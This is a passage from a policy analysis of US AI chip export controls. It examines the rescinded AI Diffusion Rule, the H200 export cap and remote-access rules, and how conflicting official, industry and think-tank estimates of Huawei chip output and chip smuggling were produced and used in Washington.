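On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The public comment period also had two days left. BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, Kharon reports. These reasons closely follow the objections of industry and foreign governments, and neither depends on an estimate of how many chips those countries needed or how many would leak to China.

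The decision also deprived outside analysts of official data they could have used to check their estimates. BIS had set up a public table to show how much computing power it had licensed to each country, though the table would have left out small orders and the chips of approved companies.

The formal rescission took another 18 months, during which companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of it, including the country caps and the controls on AI models, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips, and it still claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are shipped.

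### A cap that depends on American sales

By then BIS had adopted a different kind of limit. In January 2026, after a debate in the White House, it opened the way for licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. The rule limits these exports to 50 percent of sales to American customers. Converting 790 million TPP into H100s takes only simple arithmetic, but converting this percentage into a number of chips requires knowing how many the manufacturers sold in the United States.

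IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that American customers had bought a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips in the previous year, which would allow about 890,000 to go to China. That is nearly 18 times the number the Diffusion Rule would have let India import under its three-year country cap. A 10 percent error in the estimate of American sales would change the number allowed to China by 89,000 chips, which is more than India's entire cap.

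Nvidia and AMD hold the sales records, and a higher American total lets them sell more to China. BIS can ask for the records when a company applies for a license, but outsiders cannot repeat the check. The 890,000 is a ceiling, and actual shipments depend on whether BIS approves the applications and Chinese customers buy.

IAPS expected exports at the ceiling to raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. It also concluded that American exporters could hardly verify who used the chips after they arrived, since a buyer could move them or rent them out. A limit on the total is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on military use, if officials have reliable sales figures.

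In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted new volume tiers for exports worldwide, with lighter review for small orders and more conditions for large ones, but it withdrew the draft that month.

### Remote access and the 12 million TPP threshold

BIS guidance from May 2026 still required a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes. But such a company could rent chips that someone else had imported. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a license for chips that a supplier knows will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centers already above that threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

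The threshold, about 758 H100s, is small for a training cluster. At a third of their advertised 16-bit speed, they would take nearly 13 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about five months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek's V3. The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group that shares work over a network, so an operator may be able to serve more Chinese customers by keeping its sites separate. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the number and the method of adding up sites.

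The BIS (2026) press release gives no reason for choosing a threshold of 12 million TPP. That equals the total for 200 GB300s, and also for 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP limit from the 2023 rule. Such matches are easy to find once the threshold is known, so neither shows how BIS chose it. Officials may simply have liked a round number.

BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This arrangement makes it harder to tell whose estimates, if any, the number is based on.

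The government justified adding license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by describing them in the rule as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion," Stan reports. That phrase gives no measure of the risk or of what is normal. Outside analysts had pointed to some of the same countries. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues described rapid data center construction in Malaysia and Brazil as a reason for Washington's concern, but they said the same about India, which is not among the five.

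Companies with headquarters in the United States can still send chips to their operations in these countries without a license if the exporter files monthly reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that Singapore's government said it was studying the details, and warned that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom.

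## Do secrecy and lobbying distort the figures used in Washington?

Much of the argument over whether the chip controls work has come from disagreement about how many AI chips Huawei can make and how many American chips reach China illegally. Analysts now roughly agree on Huawei's output for 2025, so what officials said at the time can be checked. The number of American chips reaching China illegally is still unsettled.

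### Huawei's output

On June 12, 2025, BIS head Kessler gave Congress the official figure of 200,000 Huawei Ascend AI chips for that year. He expected Huawei to deliver most of them inside China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He also warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security," because China was catching up quickly.

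McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report for paying subscribers, estimated 805,000 and called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark."

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A million dies are therefore enough for at most half a million 910Cs, and only if Huawei also has about four million stacks of memory.

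China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best equipment, and many of its dies have defects. The yield, the share of dies that work, falls exponentially as dies get larger. Suppose a wafer has one random defect for every five square centimeters. About 26 percent of dies the size of the 910C's, roughly 665 square millimeters, would have no defect, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies, the size Epoch AI gives for Huawei's next chip. An analyst who guesses the defect rate wrong can easily get the yield wrong by a factor of two.

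In 2025, however, Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had already made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei got through a shell company in violation of the controls. Huawei also had foreign memory. BIS announced its memory controls on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, and that China's total supply was 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

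Kessler may have meant only what Huawei could make from Chinese parts. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000." But without seeing BIS's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether he used a narrow definition or had bad information.

Six months later the administration was using a much higher figure. On December 8, 2025, it announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Officials had concluded that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Tom's Hardware. They had also reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of these chips, performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72 of its best chips. Yet Bloomberg's sources had said earlier that Huawei planned to make only about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly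 double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

No published account seems to explain how officials reached their figure of a few million. Counting dies as chips would account for part of it, and so would ignoring the limited supply of memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all its dies, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with the memory Chinese companies could supply.

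Later counts for 2025 are very close to SemiAnalysis's. The market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. This agreement may be slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch sometimes uses other analysts' figures as inputs.

| Who | Ascend chips, 2025 | Ascend chips, 2026 |
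|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | No figure |
| Huawei's plans, as reported by Bloomberg | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, with Chinese memory only |
| White House officials, as reported by Bloomberg | No figure | "A few million" 910Cs |
| IDC | 812,000 | No figure |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million, of which 430,000 are 910Cs |

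If the later counts are right, Kessler's number was about a quarter of the real one, and the White House's was several times too high. SemiAnalysis forecast 2025 well but did not foresee how Huawei would get around the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch thinks half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use such memory, in a design meant for reading a user's prompt. Reading the prompt depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. High-bandwidth memory is still scarce. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making it in volume in late November 2026.

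Each official number suited the argument it was used to support. Kessler was testifying about his agency's budget, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing notice, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), and a low number suggested that the agency's controls were working. The White House's high number helped it defend a sale by suggesting that withholding the H200 would achieve little. But this is only evidence of a motive, and Kessler's warning about China's progress fits poorly with an attempt to play down Huawei.

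A more accurate count of Huawei's chips might not have changed the decision. In an extreme case where Huawei made two million chips in 2026, McGuire found that they would provide about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Using 1.5 million chips, Epoch gets just under 4 percent, since Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each is rated roughly seven times as powerful.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said instead that the plan was to take market share from Huawei by selling China "lagging" chips, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports. That plan depends on how much of China's demand Huawei can meet and whether Beijing lets companies buy American chips, so Nvidia's worldwide output matters little to it. By mid-December Sacks was saying that Beijing had refused the chips to support Huawei. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia still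 had not sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Legis1, which covers Congress, reports that officials first confirmed shipments at a hearing that July.

### How Congress used private figures

Four days after the H200 announcement, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to dispute the reported reasoning. He cited SemiAnalysis to show that CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia system it outperforms, and Epoch AI for the claim that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power. He also asked for a briefing on the evidence behind the decision. Here a senior official cited private estimates directly, but he was opposing a decision the White House had already made.

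Moolenaar applied the Epoch figure slightly too broadly, since Epoch had measured the performance of GPU clusters, not of all AI chips. The distinction made little difference in this case. Based on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives the American share of computing power added since 2022 as 72 percent.

His committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek had also relied on SemiAnalysis. The firm's estimate that DeepSeek had 60,000 chips and the figure of 2,048 used to train V3 can both be true, because a company can use most of its chips for experiments and for serving customers. Critics often treated the gap as a sign of deception. The estimate also doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek got illegally, since it includes H20s that Nvidia could legally sell to China until that month.

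In November 2026 the committee published another report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on how China acquires chips and AI technology. One of its recommendations is the SCALE Act, which would limit chip exports to China based on how many chips China can make itself, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The bill is meant to stop China from importing advanced American chips while it has no domestic alternative at scale. Setting the limits would require an official estimate of Chinese output. The estimates for Huawei in 2025 differed by a factor of four, and exporters would gain from a high official figure.

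### Megaspeed

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. That total is consistent with Nvidia's audit, which attributed 136,000 chips to the company, if each chip cost about $34,000. But these are imports into Southeast Asia, and they don't show how many chips went on to China.

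The diversions that C4ADS could document individually were much smaller. It found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the available records mention explicitly.

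McGuire lists warning signs that Nvidia might have noticed. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after passing to a new Singaporean owner and three weeks after BIS tightened its rules to block sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that bought from Nvidia kept supplying it.

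Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. In late November 2026, the department added the company to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed firms.

Jensen Huang had resigned that month at the request of Nvidia's board, but he was chief executive again by the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) calls his absence brief. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In his prepared statement, he said the company had not knowingly sold to anyone who diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

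Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, so the senators still had to rely on outside estimates.

### Do secret methods give worse numbers?

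Outsiders can't rerun SemiAnalysis's model or question its sources. But the firm's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was close to the later counts, while the official estimate was far off.

The paywall may also have caused analysts' estimates to be misreported. In December 2025 McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate of Huawei's output for that year, although SemiAnalysis had given its subscribers a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He said SemiAnalysis estimated only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to its forecast for 2026. He may have been using an older estimate. His conclusion still held because he had tested 800,000 as an extreme case, but others who relied on his summary would have been misled about what analysts believed.

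Epoch publishes its methods, so readers who doubt its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 can see which part to dispute. The total includes 750,000 chips with slower memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or previously smuggled memory, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. The size of the stockpile is easier to estimate than the amount of smuggling.

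ChinaTalk's two-part study, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is just as open about its weaknesses. Its first part adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and chips rented abroad to estimate a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

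In the second part, ChinaTalk works backward from demand. It estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its AI workloads, then assumes that only 20 percent of its chips are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 also gives 2.8 million. The match depends on the 20 percent figure, which rests largely on conversations and common opinion. At 10 percent the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. ChinaTalk says that changing the rate by one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000, but that is the average between 10 and 30 percent, and near 20 percent the change is closer to 140,000. Readers can find this slip only because the calculation is public.

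Trade records are also public, so anyone can repeat Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records, which left $3.2 billion of servers unexplained. If these were all eight-chip AI servers at $350,000 to $450,000 each, they would contain between 57,000 and 73,000 chips, but this conversion relies on a guess about what was shipped.

Much of the data that could settle these disputes is in government and company files. Exporters tell BIS what they want to sell and to whom, and the law generally keeps this information confidential to protect their business. In July 2026 Warren demanded records from Kessler under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the Commerce Department to give such information to the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committees. Her main concern was a January 2025 rule that made chip manufacturers such as TSMC check their customers,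 according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, and she argued that when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, it reopened the route by which Huawei had got its TSMC dies. McGuire says the November 2026 rule restored the restrictions.

Even if Warren got everything she asked for, the public might not see it, because the same law bars members from disclosing confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. The four major American cloud providers also would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

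### Who gains from the numbers?

Nvidia has the most obvious interest, since it earns more if officials believe that Huawei is strong and smuggling is rare. It also has unusual access to the White House. Huang testified that President Trump called him twice during his absence from the company, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. None of this shows that Nvidia supplied the estimate of a few million Huawei chips. There is better evidence that Nvidia made a false claim about smuggling. Tom's Hardware quoted the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion," which federal indictments and Huang's own testimony have since contradicted.

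AI laboratories can gain from tighter controls, which hold back their Chinese competitors. Rhodium says Anthropic has a further motive, because it wants limits on the speed of AI development and argues that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. But Anthropic didn't produce any of the disputed counts of Huawei chips or smuggled chips. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs is also in tension with the company's case for chip controls, because he credited recent progress more to better algorithms than to computing power.

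Many of the think tanks share a funder, which raises a serious concern about who gets heard in Washington. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has supported CNAS, RAND, Epoch AI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The foundation is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had helped to draft Executive Order 14110 after receiving more than $15 million from the foundation that year.

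The objection about funding is much weaker against a particular estimate. The doubtful part of the CNAS smuggling model is its assumption about how many chips each seller moves, which would be doubtful whoever had paid for the work. Epoch has also published a comparison that helps the other side, estimating that a Huawei chip due in late 2026 may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar if the Huawei chip sells for around $20,000.

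SemiAnalysis sells research to clients who may make or lose money depending on the rules, and it openly campaigns for tighter ones. Patel and colleagues say the firm privately disclosed a scheme for getting restricted memory into China before writing about it. Yet its estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was four times the official one, which did not help anyone trying to show that the controls were already working. The firm attributed the high number to foreign dies and memory, and used that to argue for better enforcement.

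### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium's December 2026 scenarios depend on nearly all of these disputed numbers. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Rhodium estimates that the American lead in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 if Washington strictly enforced its limits on remote access, stopped chip smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses.

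The American lead would double if American computing power stayed the same and Chinese companies lost half of what they would otherwise have. ChinaTalk's figures give a rough idea of how uncertain that doubling is. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.36 million H100-equivalents that it bought legally or made itself, and 1.48 million that it smuggled in or rents abroad. Without the smuggled and rented chips, the lead would grow 2.1-fold, or anywhere from 1.6-fold to 3.3-fold given ChinaTalk's ranges for those two sources. Real enforcement would widen the lead by less, since it can't recover chips already in China, though Rhodium also counts the effect of withdrawing the H200 licenses.

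The main uncertainty for 2030 is how many chips China can make. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium expects a US lead of 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows fast. It also models a looser policy, in which Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers. Under that policy, the lead would be 3 to 1 with fast growth and 5 to 1 with slow growth, about the same as under strict enforcement with fast growth.
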